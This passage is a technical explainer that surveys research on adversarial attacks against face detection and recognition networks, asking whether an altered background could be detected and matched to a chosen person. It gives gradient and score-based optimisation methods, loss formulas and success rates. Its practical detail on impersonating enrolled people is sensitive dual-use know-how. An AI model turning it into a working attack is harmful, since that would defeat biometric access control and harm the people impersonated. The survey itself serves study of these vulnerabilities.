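without changing any pixel value by more than ε or pushing it outside the range that an image file can store. Some researchers replace the fixed limit with a penalty and maximise S(δ) - λ‖δ‖², where a larger λ keeps the picture closer to the original.

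To choose δ, the software computes the gradient of S by working backwards through the network's layers. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the similarity would change if that value increased slightly. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the attacker adjusts the picture.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a method that needs only one gradient. They used it to make classifiers give wrong answers. Applied to matching a template, it becomes

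x' = x + ε · sign(gradient of S)

Every pixel value moves by the full ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative. All the small effects then push the similarity in the same direction. If S were a linear function of the pixels, it would rise by

ε × number of pixel values × mean absolute gradient

A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In this example, each value can change by at most 4/255, or four of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. If the mean absolute gradient is 0.001, a figure chosen only for illustration, the similarity rises by 37,632 × 4/255 × 0.001, or about 0.59. An image of a hedge that started at a cosine similarity of 0 with the target would end well above the ArcFace threshold of 0.36.

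Each pixel value adds only about 0.000016 to the similarity, but there are tens of thousands of them. Random noise of the same strength would have a much smaller effect, because about half of its changes would lower the similarity and largely cancel the rest. Its typical effect grows with the square root of the number of values, so in this example it would be about 0.003. A background can therefore remain unmatched under ordinary camera noise but match a person after a computed change that is no larger.

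### Why the estimate is only a guide

A cosine can't exceed 1, but with a limit of 8/255 the same formula predicts a rise of 1.18. The full expression for the gradient shows where the straight line bends:

gradient of S = Jᵀ(t - S·u) / ‖f(x)‖

Here u is the embedding scaled to length 1, f(x) is the embedding before scaling, and J contains the rate at which each number in f(x) changes with each pixel value. The term in brackets has length √(1 - S²), which is 1 at a similarity of 0, 0.93 at 0.36, and 0.44 at 0.9. The curve of the cosine therefore hardly slows the attacker before the similarity reaches the match threshold. On its own, it would reduce the gain in the example only from 0.59 to about 0.56.

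Changes in J can cause much larger errors. J describes the network's response to the original picture, so some of the directions it gave may be wrong after a big step. How soon this happens depends on the network. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a digit classifier's raw scores formed nearly straight segments along the gradient direction over a wide range of step sizes.

The formula also divides by the length of the unscaled embedding. If a hedge produces a short embedding, a given change in the network's raw output rotates the embedding further, which helps the attacker. But a hedge may activate fewer of the network's features, which would make J smaller. The net effect has to be measured, and the gradient of 0.001 is not a measured value for either hedges or faces.

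Some backgrounds leave less room for change. In an entirely black frame, pixel values can't decrease. If half of the computed changes are decreases, they have no effect, and the estimated gain drops to about 0.30, which is no longer enough for a match.

Attackers usually take many small steps, computing a new gradient after each one and bringing any pixel value that has moved beyond the limit back to it. Small steps help with the changes in J because each gradient only has to be accurate over a short distance. They also let the software stop as soon as the similarity passes the threshold, so the final change is often smaller than the one a single large step would need.

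### Starting from noise

An attacker who has no original picture to preserve can start from random pixels and change them without limit. Researchers first explored this with classifiers of digits and objects. They already called inputs that belong to none of a classifier's categories the "rubbish class", and traditionally handled them by giving the classifier an extra output. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015) revived interest in the problem under the name "fooling images".

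Nguyen and colleagues mostly used an evolutionary search, which needs the classifier's scores but not its gradients. The search keeps the best image found so far for each category, alters a copy at random, and keeps the copy if it scores higher. In one version, each pixel varies separately, so the images look like television static. In the other, a small formula computes each pixel's colour from its position, which produces repeating, symmetrical patterns. The percentages below are softmax probabilities for images that people could not recognise as belonging to the category.

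| Classifier | Kind of image | Length of search | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Static | 200 generations | 99.99% |
| Handwritten digits | Patterns | 200 generations | 99.99% |
| 1,000 kinds of object | Static | 20,000 generations | 21.6% |
| 1,000 kinds of object | Patterns | 5,000 generations | 88.1% |

The static was much less successful with the object classifier, which reached 99% confidence for only 45 of its 1,000 categories. Nguyen's team had more success when they started from the average training image plus slight noise and followed the gradient until the object classifier was 99.99% confident. The resulting images were still mostly unrecognisable. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) reports similar confidence for gradient searches that started from pure noise, against digit classifiers and stronger classifiers of small photographs.

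Goodfellow and colleagues argue that long searches are unnecessary, at least for small images. They gave unaltered random noise to a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten categories, and it assigned some category a probability above 50% for 93.4% of the samples. About half of these errors were "frog" and none were "airplane", so it is harder for an attacker to get a particular label than to get any label. A single gradient step from a noise sample still produced the chosen label 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. They expected the success rate to fall with more categories, because a step towards one category can accidentally make another more likely.

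Nguyen's team suggested that someone might use noise to compromise a security camera that relies on face recognition, but they did not test a face network. Their confidence figures are softmax probabilities, which can be high even when the cosine similarity is too low for a match. Results on fooling images make an attack on a face embedding plausible but don't measure how often it would succeed.

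Zhmoginov and Sandler (2016), in *Inverting face embeddings with convolutional neural networks*, worked with an actual face recognition network. They used a version of FaceNet that turns a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into 128 numbers. Given only an embedding, they wanted to recover a realistic picture of the person. They minimised

distance between F(p) and e + R(p)

where p is the picture, F the network, e the target embedding and R a set of penalties, called regularisers, on pictures that don't look like faces.

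The regularisers were essential. Zhmoginov and Sandler point out that, among the pictures that share an embedding, unacceptable ones far outnumber realistic faces. Some contain glimpses of a face in various orientations, and others look like random noise. Without regularisers, the search ended at a picture very close to its starting point, so starting from noise produced something like noise.

To get a face, they added a total variation penalty, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth pictures. They also used a guiding image, a photograph or drawing of some other face, and penalised differences between the activations that it and the new picture produced in the network's middle layers. When they gave the guiding image little weight, the result often contained many fragments of faces, and when they gave it too much, the result was almost indistinguishable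 from the guiding image. In *Synthesizing Normalized Faces from Facial Identity Features*, Cole, Belanger and colleagues (2017) similarly judged the results of adjusting pixels directly to be intriguing but not realistic, even with heavy regularisation, and trained a separate network to generate the faces instead.

When Zhmoginov and Sandler increased the total variation penalty, the pictures became more recognisable to people, but their embeddings moved further from the target. The search is optimised to match the target embedding, and requiring the picture to look like the person as well makes the match less close. An attacker who only wants a match can drop that requirement.

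This is probably the most direct evidence that images without a proper face can match a face network's embedding. But Zhmoginov and Sandler measured distance to the target embedding and did not count how many noise-like pictures would pass a match threshold. Some of their failed pictures also contained pieces of faces, and it is debatable whether a crop with half an eye and several noses counts as a non-face image.

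### Starting from a photograph

In an attack on a background, the starting picture has to survive. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, describe a general method that moves a photograph's features towards any chosen target while changing the photograph little. The name stands for "layerwise origin-target synthesis". For a starting image x and a target list of features t, it uses the gradient of

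½ ‖t - f(x)‖²

This is a squared straight-line distance, but the method can also work against a system that compares cosines, because features equal to the template have a cosine of 1 with it.

At each step, the algorithm divides the gradient by its largest absolute value, so the most affected pixel value moves by one level out of 255 and the others move by less. It subtracts the result from the image and keeps the values between 0 and 255. Then it rounds a copy to whole numbers, as an image file requires, and checks whether the copy matches. If not, it continues from the unrounded version so that small changes can accumulate. It stops at the first match or after 500 steps.

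Rozsa and colleagues tested the method on the VGG Face network. For each of 2,622 people, they averaged the features of up to 50 photographs to make a template. They used about 341 million comparisons between different people to set match thresholds at a false match rate of 0.1%. The thresholds were a straight-line distance of 630.46 and a cosine distance of 0.1544, which is a cosine similarity of about 0.85, compared with 0.36 for ArcFace at the same false match rate.

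They chose twelve people as attackers, with one photograph each. Six were among the 2,622 people and six were not. The algorithm tried to turn each photograph into every other person in the gallery, which makes 31,458 attempts for each system:

| System under attack | What the algorithm imitated | Success within 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with a fixed list of people | The output for the target | 98.4% |
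| Classifier with a fixed list of people | The target's template | 98.3% |
| Straight-line distance to the template | The target's template | 100% |
| Cosine distance to the template | The target's template | 100% |

Against the classifier, every attacker failed to match roughly the same 41 to 45 targets, perhaps because the network was poor at recognising those people at all. The changes needed were also less visible for the two systems that compared features, and least visible for the one that used cosine distance. On a scale where 1 means that the altered photograph looks identical to the original, each of the six outside attackers averaged between 0.989 and 0.996 against that system.

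The cosine system was easier to attack, even though the softmax probability was the easier goal in the calculation with random embeddings. That calculation concerned a crop that resembled nobody, whereas this attack started from a clear photograph of somebody else and had to make the classifier rank the target above 2,621 other people. The networks and thresholds also differed.

Rozsa and colleagues found that a distinctive face, such as Hugh Laurie's, needed stronger changes than one closer to the average. This doesn't establish whether a non-face image, such as a photograph of a hedge, would need stronger changes still. If the hedge's embedding falls in the unrecognizable cluster, it starts about as far from the target as a stranger's face does. The difficulty would then depend on how strongly the hedge's pixels affect the embedding. The LOTS experiments didn't measure this for non-face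 images, because all twelve starting images were faces.

The formula does not require the starting image to be a face. A brief search found no report of the same experiment on a face recognition network with an object or a scene as the starting image. This may be partly because of how the attack is usually defined. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) defines impersonation as altering a picture of one person so that the system recognises another while people still see the first. Under this definition, the starting image is always a picture of a person. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) likewise describes the field in terms of altered face images.

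The LOTS algorithm limits the number of steps but not the total change to a pixel. Rozsa and colleagues report that attempts longer than 500 steps produced highly visible changes. Such changes look like damage on a photograph of a person, but they might look like a face on a plain wall. Experimenters using walls would therefore also have to cap the change or ask people what they saw.

### Objects and scenes in other networks

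Researchers have run close relatives of this experiment on networks that recognise objects. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source image and a guide image, and looked for the image I that solves

minimise ‖φ(I) - φ(guide)‖², with no pixel value further than 10 levels out of 255 from the source

where φ gives the activations in a chosen layer. They paired photographs at random, so the source and guide usually had nothing in common. Using 100 pairs and one object classifier, they found that the classifier gave the altered image the guide's label in 95% of cases and never gave it the source's label. With other networks, including one trained on scenes, the share was between 97% and 100%. People could see little or no trace of the guide in the altered images.

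The effect was larger than the labels show, because the activations also moved close to the guide's. In many cases the altered image was the guide's nearest neighbour among the images compared. This result is more relevant to a face system, which compares embeddings and has no list of labels. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) includes the same method in its tests on face recognition, but it again starts with faces.

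Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019), in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, come closer to the matching step of a face system. They attacked image search engines, which turn each picture into a list of numbers of length 1 and return the stored pictures with the most similar lists. They wanted users to be able to search for a private picture without revealing it. Starting from a photograph of a flower, they minimised

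1 - (cosine similarity to the target picture) + λ‖change to the flower‖²

This is the same optimization problem that a face attacker solves when the size of the change is penalized, except that the target is a building instead of a person. The altered image of the flower still looked like a flower, but it retrieved the same results as the photograph of the building.

They also found that the result depends on which part of the network's activity the attacker matches. When they matched the full grid of activations, which records where in the picture each feature occurs, parts of the building could become visible on the flower. Matching only a summary that ignored location avoided this. Similarly, an attack that matches a person's activations position by position might leave a faint face on the wall, while one that matches only the final embedding would be less likely to.

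Resizing caused another problem because the computed changes tend to be fine-grained, and programs that shrink pictures handle fine detail differently. The list of numbers could therefore change noticeably from one program to another. Tolias and colleagues made the attack less sensitive to these differences by blurring the image slightly during the search. A face system also rotates and rescales each region before computing its embedding, so a change that works on a finished crop could fail once placed in the original photograph, even if the detector selects the right region.

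These experiments show that changes people barely notice can give a photograph features similar to those of an unrelated photograph. Making a face network match a hedge to a person is a somewhat different problem. An object classifier has trained on many kinds of scenery, so both the source and the guide resemble its training images, whereas a hedge is unlike nearly everything a face network has trained on. Zhmoginov and Sandler's searches from noise suggest that starting with such an unfamiliar image is not much of an obstacle. Someone with full access to a face network could probably make most backgrounds match a chosen person, but the size of the change required is unknown.

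### When the attacker sees only scores

An attacker without the model's weights can't compute a gradient, but can estimate one if the system returns its similarity scores. If two slightly different versions of a picture score 0.21 and 0.19 against the target, the attacker moves the picture towards the first version, then repeats the process with another random pair of changes. Each comparison gives the slope in only one direction, so the search needs many comparisons.

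In *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025), Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues used this idea to reconstruct people's faces from scores alone. They reduced the number of possible directions by using eigenfaces, as Turk and Pentland had in 1991. Every candidate picture was an average face plus a mixture of 1,024 eigenfaces, so the search adjusted 1,024 numbers instead of tens of thousands of pixel values. It began with several short runs, continued from the best one, and took about 20,000 steps in total, with two scores per step.

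To test the results, the researchers replaced one photograph in each matching pair from a standard benchmark with a reconstruction. ArcFace, the network whose scores had guided the search, classified 99.78% of pairs correctly, compared with 99.83% for the real photographs. FaceNet, which was not used in the search, classified 92.23% correctly, compared with 99.18%. During longer searches, ArcFace's similarity score kept rising, while FaceNet's levelled off after 20,000 to 25,000 steps and sometimes fell. The later steps were apparently fitting peculiarities of ArcFace without improving the likeness.

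All of the candidates looked like faces because they were built from eigenfaces, so the study doesn't show that scores can guide a background to a match. An attacker could run the same kind of search on other patterns or on the pixels themselves. The number of comparisons usually grows roughly in proportion to the number of values to adjust, and a 112 by 112 colour crop has about 37 times as many values as the eigenface search, which would raise 20,000 steps to more than 700,000. The evolutionary searches by Nguyen and colleagues also relied on scores alone, and static was much harder to evolve than regular patterns when there were 1,000 categories. A search for a matching background would probably also need to adjust patterns instead of individual pixels.

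An attacker can also compute the change on a network they have and hope that it works on the target system. For object classifiers, this transfers poorly when the attacker wants a specific answer. Sabour and colleagues found that other networks misclassified 54% of their altered images on average, but usually did not give them the guide's label. In Nguyen's experiments, a second classifier with a different design gave about a fifth of the fooling images the same label as the first. The reconstructed faces did much better with FaceNet, perhaps because a picture that really resembles a person should match in any good network. A wall that matches only because of one network's quirks lacks that resemblance.

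In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) generated synthetic faces that a commercial service matched to chosen people who looked different. To do this, they used the scores the service returned for a single batch of 100 images. In one test, over 93% of attempts succeeded at the service's default threshold, but the images were all synthetic faces, not backgrounds.

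In the same study, the researchers also worked in the opposite direction, synthesising faces to match unaltered non-face images. These were pictures of flowers, small photographs of animals and vehicles, and random pixels. On two open-source networks, with a threshold chosen for accuracy on a standard set of faces, the success rate was 12% to 58% for flowers, 16% to 52% for the small photographs and 61% to 92% for random pixels. On the first network, the rate was only 12% to 16% for flowers, compared with 85% to 88% when the targets were real faces.

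Geometry partly explains why a face can match a flower. Kim and colleagues build each synthetic face from about 100 basic directions in the 512-dimensional embedding space. They prove that if a target embedding points in a random direction, the squared cosine between it and the closest mixture of k directions averages k/512. For 100 directions, this corresponds to a cosine of about 0.44, well above the open-source networks' thresholds of around 0.2. In practice the faces matched less closely than this, because the attackers had to work with their own network and estimate the rest from scores.

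The high rate for random pixels may be less impressive than it looks. If a network gives nearly the same embedding to every picture of random pixels, a face that matches one will match most of the 10,000 targets, so the attempts are not independent. The flowers are a better test, and they show that an ordinary non-face photograph can have an embedding close enough to that of a face-like picture to pass a threshold of about 0.2. But the researchers could choose the face freely to suit each flower, while someone who wants a flower to match a particular enrolled person has to alter the flower.

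## How a background region gets past the face detector

Suppose an attacker has altered a crop of a hedge until it matches an enrolled person. A full system makes its own crop, so its detector has to find a face in that part of the hedge and mark eyes, a nose and a mouth among the leaves. If the detector finds no face there, or marks those features in different places than the attacker assumed, the match may be lost.

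### How a detector scores candidate boxes

Many modern face detectors lay a dense grid of candidate boxes, called anchors, over the image and score how likely each one is to contain a face. In *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (2019), Yang, Wei and colleagues attacked a detector that places square anchors of 16, 32, 64 and 128 pixels at every fourth pixel in each direction. A frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels has 320 × 180 positions with four anchors each, so the detector scores 230,400 boxes.

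During training, software compares the anchors with faces that people have labelled, using a measure called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one of them covers

Two squares of the same size have an IoU of 0.75 / 1.25, or 0.6, when one is shifted sideways by a quarter of its width. In this detector, anchors with an IoU above 0.6 with a labelled face serve as examples of faces, and anchors below 0.4 serve as examples of background. Unlike a recognition network, a face detector therefore learns from a lot of background, so it should reject an unaltered hedge more reliably.

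The detector drops every box that scores below a threshold. Where several remaining boxes overlap heavily, it keeps only the one with the highest score. An attacker therefore needs only one box above the threshold to get a wall detected, whereas hiding a face requires lowering the score of every good box on it.

Older detectors can be stricter in this respect. MTCNN, which comes with the most popular public version of FaceNet according to *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system* (2019), runs three networks in turn, and a background region has to pass all three. The first scores windows of 12 by 12 pixels, the second refines the boxes that survive, and the third refines them again and marks the five facial landmarks.

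A false positive is a box that passes the threshold but doesn't overlap any labelled face enough. Researchers differ on how much overlap they require. If the minimum IoU is 0.5, a box that is the right size but more than a third of its width off centre counts as a false positive, even if it contains most of a face.

### How often detectors accept ordinary backgrounds

In the 2024 watchlist competition, which required an IoU of only 0.2, Kasım and colleagues measured how false positives rise as a detector finds more faces.

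| False boxes allowed | Faces found by RetinaFace | Faces found by MTCNN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 images | 60% | not reached |
| 1 per 10 images | 90% | 74% |
| 1 per image | 95% | 85% |

With one false positive allowed per 1,000 images, the best detector found only 26% of the faces. Operators also can't set the false positive rate exactly in advance. When the organisers chose thresholds on one set of images and applied them to another, some detectors produced quite different numbers of false positives.

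Detectors do better on easier photographs. *RefineFace* (2019) reports finding 99.11% of the faces in FDDB, a benchmark of 2,845 images, with 1,000 false positives, or about one for every three images. It used corrected labels because the original FDDB labels missed many real faces, and detections of those faces counted as high-scoring false positives.

Current figures for scenes without people seem to be available only for detectors that look for whole bodies. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) covers 4,400 forest images with nobody in them. At a score threshold of 0.25, OmDet-Turbo detected a person in 43% of the images, GroundingDINO in 27%, and OWLv2 in none. These detectors search for whatever the user names in text, so the percentages don't apply to face detectors, but they show that the choice of detector can matter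 more than the scenery.

Objects that resemble faces are a harder test for a face detector than ordinary background such as a hedge. In *Seeing Faces in Things*, Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) collected 5,000 web images in which people see a face in an object, an effect called pareidolia, and removed any that contained real human or animal faces. They ran two versions of RetinaFace on the images and measured average precision, which is high when a detector finds the marked "faces" and ranks them above its other detections. The smaller version scored 7.9% and the larger one 2.8%, so both missed most of the objects.

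Some of this resistance comes from training only on human faces. When Hamilton and colleagues trained the detectors further on animal faces, the scores rose to 16.7% and 15.4%. Training on the face-like objects raised the scores to 33.9% and 27.1%. Broadening a detector to catch unusual faces may therefore also make it accept more objects.

Hamilton and colleagues also proposed a simple model of which textures produce accidental faces. A face needs the right feature in each of four regions, for the two eyes, the nose and the mouth, and no wrong feature in any of them. If each kind of feature turns up at random λ times per region on average, the chance of exactly one right feature in a region is λe^(-λ), and the chance of none of the three wrong kinds is e^(-3λ). For all four regions together,

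P = (λe^(-λ) × e^(-3λ))⁴ = λ⁴e^(-16λ)

This probability is largest at λ = 1/4, at about 1 in 14,000. A smooth wall has too few features and dense foliage has too many. The team also generated 5,000 images of random noise, from very smooth to very fine. Their retrained detectors found the most "faces" at medium complexity, as did human volunteers, although the detectors used a low cut-off of 10% confidence. So a moderately textured background may be the easiest starting point for an attacker.

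### Patches that turned into faces

Yang, Wei and colleagues wanted to hide faces from detectors, but the patterns they computed also created false detections. They looked for a single "universal" patch that would work on any face. The patch was a square of 128 by 128 pixels, which they shrank to half the width of each face and pasted on the forehead. They kept the detector's weights fixed and adjusted only the patch P, using WIDER FACE, a set of 32,203 images with 393,703 labelled faces. Their basic method, Patch-IoU, maximises

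L(P) = -(1/N) × (log S_1 + log S_2 + ... + log S_N)

where S_1 to S_N are the scores of all anchors whose IoU with a real face exceeds 0.6. The loss grows as these scores approach zero.

They tested the patches on other WIDER FACE images with a strict score threshold of 0.99. The results below are for the easiest subset. Precision is the share of reported boxes that contain a real face, and recall is the share of real faces that the detector found.

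| What covered part of each face | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.0% | 73.4% |
| Random noise | 99.1% | 54.9% |
| An ordinary photograph of a face (three tried) | 51.8% to 98.4% | 30.2% to 39.5% |
| Patch-IoU, starting from noise | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Patch-Score | 98.5% | 25.5% |
| Patch-Score-Focal | 98.4% | 23.1% |
| Patch-Combination | 98.2% | 20.6% |

Recall fell to 2.7%, as the researchers intended. Precision also fell to about 2.7%, or about 36 false boxes for each real face found. The patch had come to look like a face to people, and the detector detected it as one. This happened whether the search started from noise, a lemon, a bottle or a parachute, and also with other patch positions and sizes and three other detector designs.

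Nothing prevented this, partly because the loss includes only anchors whose IoU with the face is above 0.6. A patch half as wide as a face covers a quarter of its area, so a box drawn tightly around the patch has an IoU of about 0.25 with the face. The loss excluded that box, so its score could rise freely.

The detector no longer accepted the patches from the three variants in the table as faces, but these patches hid real faces less completely than Patch-IoU did. Patch-Score lowers the score of every anchor above 0.5, wherever it lies. Patch-Score-Focal does the same but gives more weight to the highest scores. Patch-Combination lowers the scores of anchors that are above 0.5 and also have an IoU above 0.3 with either the face or the patch.

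The accidental result is the more useful one for attacking a background, because it shows that an optimiser can turn a picture of a lemon into something that a detector accepts as a face. The false detections also carried over between detector designs. Patches computed on one of three other detectors reduced the first detector's precision to between 33% and 43%. But people see a face in the finished patch, so a wall with the patch on it is closer to a wall with a poster of a face than to an ordinary background. The test images were also photographs of people with the patch pasted on.

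### Changing the background behind a person

Okano, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Remote Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Detectors with Tiling and Scaling*, tried to protect people's privacy by changing the background to disturb face detection without touching the face, which they call a remote attack. They cut out the person, filled the background with copies of a computed patch, and put the person back in front. Each copy had 5.58 times the area of the face.

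Their loss is meant to create false positives close to the real face, so that the detector reports a box in slightly the wrong place. It uses only boxes whose IoU with the face is between 0.3 and 0.6, and for each of these, with confidence p, it adds

-log(1 - p)

This term grows as the confidence rises. The paper's stated goal is to minimise the loss, but that would lower the confidence instead of raising it, so the sign in the printed formula is probably a mistake.

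The result was compared with those of two older patches, which were designed for general object detectors and placed at random positions. The output of the face detector, S3FD, on the unaltered images was treated as correct, so by definition there were no false positives before the attack.

| Pattern | False positives, 3,000 images of people walking | False positives, 3,000 press-conference images |
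|---|---|---|
| DPatch | 0 | 617 |
| Lee and Kolter's patch | 38,235 | 26,866 |
| Okano's tiled patch | 7 | 56 |

The new loss produced hardly any false positives. Okano and colleagues suggest that the search had trouble starting because boxes on an unaltered image overlap the face almost perfectly, and the loss ignores any box with an IoU above 0.6. The tiled patch did hide about a third of the faces in the walking images, but only 3% of those in the press-conference images.

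Lee and Kolter's patch, which maximises the detector's training loss, produced nearly 13 false positives per image of people walking. This is probably the clearest evidence that a computed pattern can make a face detector report many faces that are not there. The pattern is plainly visible, though, and some of the false boxes may include part of the real face. Nobody tested whether a recognition network would match the boxes to anyone.

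### Images that people do not see as faces

In *Spoofing 2D Face Detection*, McCoyd and Wagner (2016) tried to fool a detector with images in which people would not notice a face. They attacked Viola-Jones, an older detector that compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles in the image. It outputs only "face" or "no face", so they could not use gradients.

Two researchers began with a photograph of a face and a cover image, such as plain white, sand or granite. Their software picked a pixel at random, moved its brightness halfway towards the cover image, and kept the change only if the Viola-Jones detector still found a face. After many steps, the granite, sand and white versions no longer stood out as faces to the researchers, but the detector still accepted them. Simply blending the two pictures had failed. The detector stopped finding the face once the blend was more than 16% granite,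 while people could still see it until the blend reached 58% granite.

The images stopped working when McCoyd and Wagner showed them on a tablet and filmed the tablet with a webcam. So they simulated the camera's blur, noise and contrast changes, and kept an edit to the image only if the detector found a face in all ten simulated captures. With a white cover image, this produced what they call abstract dot art. Viola-Jones found a face in 97% of real webcam captures of one such image, and in 70% of captures of a later, better disguised version. The version with a granite cover image failed because the detector stopped finding the face while people could still see it.

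These pictures started as faces, but the finished versions are close to non-face images. The evidence is also limited because the researchers themselves judged the pictures and did not try to match them to anyone, and because Viola-Jones is much simpler than RetinaFace.

### How far the surroundings matter

A detector's score for a box also depends on pixels outside the box. The theoretical receptive field of a score is the set of all pixels that can affect it. Their influence usually falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve, so most of it comes from a smaller central area, called the effective receptive field.

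Yang, Wiliem and colleagues (2017), in *Using LIP to Gloss Over Faces in Single-Stage Face Detection Networks*, measured this area while trying to hide faces. They defined it as the part that holds 90% of the influence, and used 80 by 80 pixel squares for small faces and 140 by 140 pixel squares for large ones. In one experiment they pasted copies of a 30-pixel-wide face onto a blank image at intervals of 40 pixels, so the areas that influenced neighbouring faces overlapped.

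Two standard attacks always hid a single face from the detector, but they hid only 18.3% and 11.0% of the faces when the image contained 81 copies, because the change computed for one face disrupted the changes for its neighbours. When the researchers computed each face's change separately and cropped the change to the effective receptive field, one of the attacks hid more than 90% of the 81 copies. Cropping the photograph before computing the change didn't work because it removed surroundings that the detector uses.

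The same interference could affect a background attack, so an attacker who tries to make several parts of a wall pass as faces should space them well apart. An isolated region may also let the attacker put some of the changes meant for the detector outside the aligned crop. The detector responds to pixels around the crop, but the recognition network receives only the crop itself, so those changes would not disturb the match. This follows from how the two networks receive the image, but it still needs testing.

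### What alignment does to a fine perturbation

When software rotates or rescales a region, it computes most new pixels as weighted averages of nearby old ones. If the alignment moves the image by half a pixel both horizontally and vertically, each new pixel is the average of four old ones. When the computed changes at neighbouring pixels are unrelated, only one of the four still raises the similarity as intended, and the effects of the others cancel out on average. In the earlier example, a change of four brightness levels raised the cosine similarity by about 0.59. After this shift, the gain would be about 0.15, well below the ArcFace threshold of 0.36. Smoother perturbations would lose less of their effect.

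An attacker can account for alignment by including it in the optimisation. Each pixel in the aligned crop is a weighted average of original pixels, which has a simple gradient, so the optimiser can favour changes that survive the averaging. But the attacker also has to predict where the detector will put the landmarks, and changing the pixels can move them. If the eye landmarks are 40 pixels apart and one moves up by 3 pixels, aligning by the eyes alone would rotate the crop by about 4 degrees. Pixels at the edge of a 112-pixel crop would then move by about 4 pixels. Using all five landmarks reduces the error, but a wall has no real facial features to keep the landmarks steady.

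This is a bigger obstacle in some systems than in others. In the watchlist competition, the detector behind the DaliFace entry supplied only boxes, so the software resized them without using landmarks. A commercial entry from Dermalog checked whether each landmark was hidden and discarded faces that looked unreliable. A wall would have to pass that check too, but the check also discarded about one in six of the enrolled people's faces.

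### Satisfying both networks at once

An attack on a whole system can combine the two goals in one calculation. In the earlier notation, the attacker looks for the change δ that maximises

cosine similarity of f(align(x + δ)) and t, plus α × detector score of x + δ

where α sets how much the detector's score counts. Singh, Kakizaki and Araki (2023), in *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components*, used a sum of this kind, with straight-line distance in place of cosine similarity. They altered photographs of five people by adding large eyeglass frames and computing the pattern on the frames. They had full access to both MTCNN and the recognition network.

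When the frames had a random pattern, the average score from MTCNN's first network fell from 0.78–0.93 to about 0.5, and the detector no longer found the faces. With the computed pattern, the score rose again to 0.85–0.95. The attack on the whole system succeeded every time for four of the five people and 67% of the time for the other. When Singh and colleagues attacked only the detector or only the recognition network, the overall success rate stayed below 50%.

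Their detection term would have to be changed to work on a hedge. It sums the scores only at positions that the detector already classified as a face in the original photograph. A hedge may have no such positions, and then the term is always zero and gives the optimiser no gradient. The attacker would have to choose a position and raise its score from near zero, while also making the same pixels produce the match.

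Printing and filming the pattern adds further difficulties. A flat pattern viewed from 60 degrees to one side appears half as wide, and an alignment step that only rotates, scales and shifts can't undo this narrowing. The attacker can optimize the pattern for average performance across many simulated angles, distances and lighting conditions, but a pattern that has to work in all of them usually needs larger changes. Wang and colleagues, who reviewed 40 papers on physical attacks, explain that changes spread across a whole image are hard to print and capture accurately, and assume that a real attacker can alter the face but not the background.

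The closest physical result on a surface other than a head comes from printed T-shirts. For *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts*, Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022) printed 100 computer-generated faces on T-shirts. Eight people wore them in eight poses, including stretching the fabric and covering their own face, for a total of 1,608 captures. Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026) report in *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* that three detectors, including RetinaFace and MTCNN, found the printed face in more than 99% of cases on average. When the attacker knew the reference photograph and hid their own face, about 99% of the attacks produced a match on two recognition systems.

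The faces printed on the cloth were still detected and matched after being photographed, but anyone looking at the shirt would see a face. Ordinary backgrounds have also passed both the detection and matching networks by accident, as in the watchlist competition at its loosest thresholds. No published test, even one using a digital file and no camera, appears to have altered a background so that a full system detects it, aligns it and matches it to a chosen person while people still see only background.

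## What these failures show about the facial features a network learns

When a network matches an altered picture of a hedge to a person and people still see only a hedge, the network and the people are judging the picture by different features. In *Adversarial Attack Type I*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018) explain that this can happen when the network uses features that people do not (unnecessary features) or ignores features that people use (missing features).

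### Two toy examples

In the first example from Tang and colleagues, every object has three features, x1, x2 and x3. People sort the objects into two classes by x1 and x2. A network trained on the same objects sorts them all correctly by x1 and x3, so its perfect score doesn't reveal that it uses a different feature. Changing x3 can change the network's answer without people noticing any difference. This is the usual adversarial attack, which the researchers call Type II. If x2 changes enough, people see an object of the other class, but the network's answer stays the same. The researchers call this a Type I attack, because Type I error is the statistical term for a false positive.

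Their second example shows how a network can ignore part of its input and still be almost perfect. Each point lies on one of two spheres in a space of 100 dimensions, with radii of 0.8 and 1.0, and the network has to determine which sphere it is on. Tang and colleagues used a small network equivalent to

f(x) = α_1 z_1² + α_2 z_2² + ... + α_90 z_90² - 1

where z is a rotated copy of x. The last ten coordinates don't appear in the formula. After training on 64 million points, the network still made less than one error per 10,000 test points. The other 90 coordinates carry about 90% of the squared length of a typical point, which is about 0.58 on the inner sphere and 0.90 on the outer one, so they are nearly always enough.

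An attacker can fool this network by taking a point on the inner sphere, leaving the 90 coordinates unchanged and raising the other ten until the point reaches the outer sphere. For a typical point, each of the ten has to be about 0.21. The network's output does not change. Random points on the outer sphere almost never have this much of their length in those ten coordinates, so more training data of the same kind would hardly help. Training data made up of photographs of people has a similar gap, because almost every photograph contains a face.

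### Changing a face without changing the match

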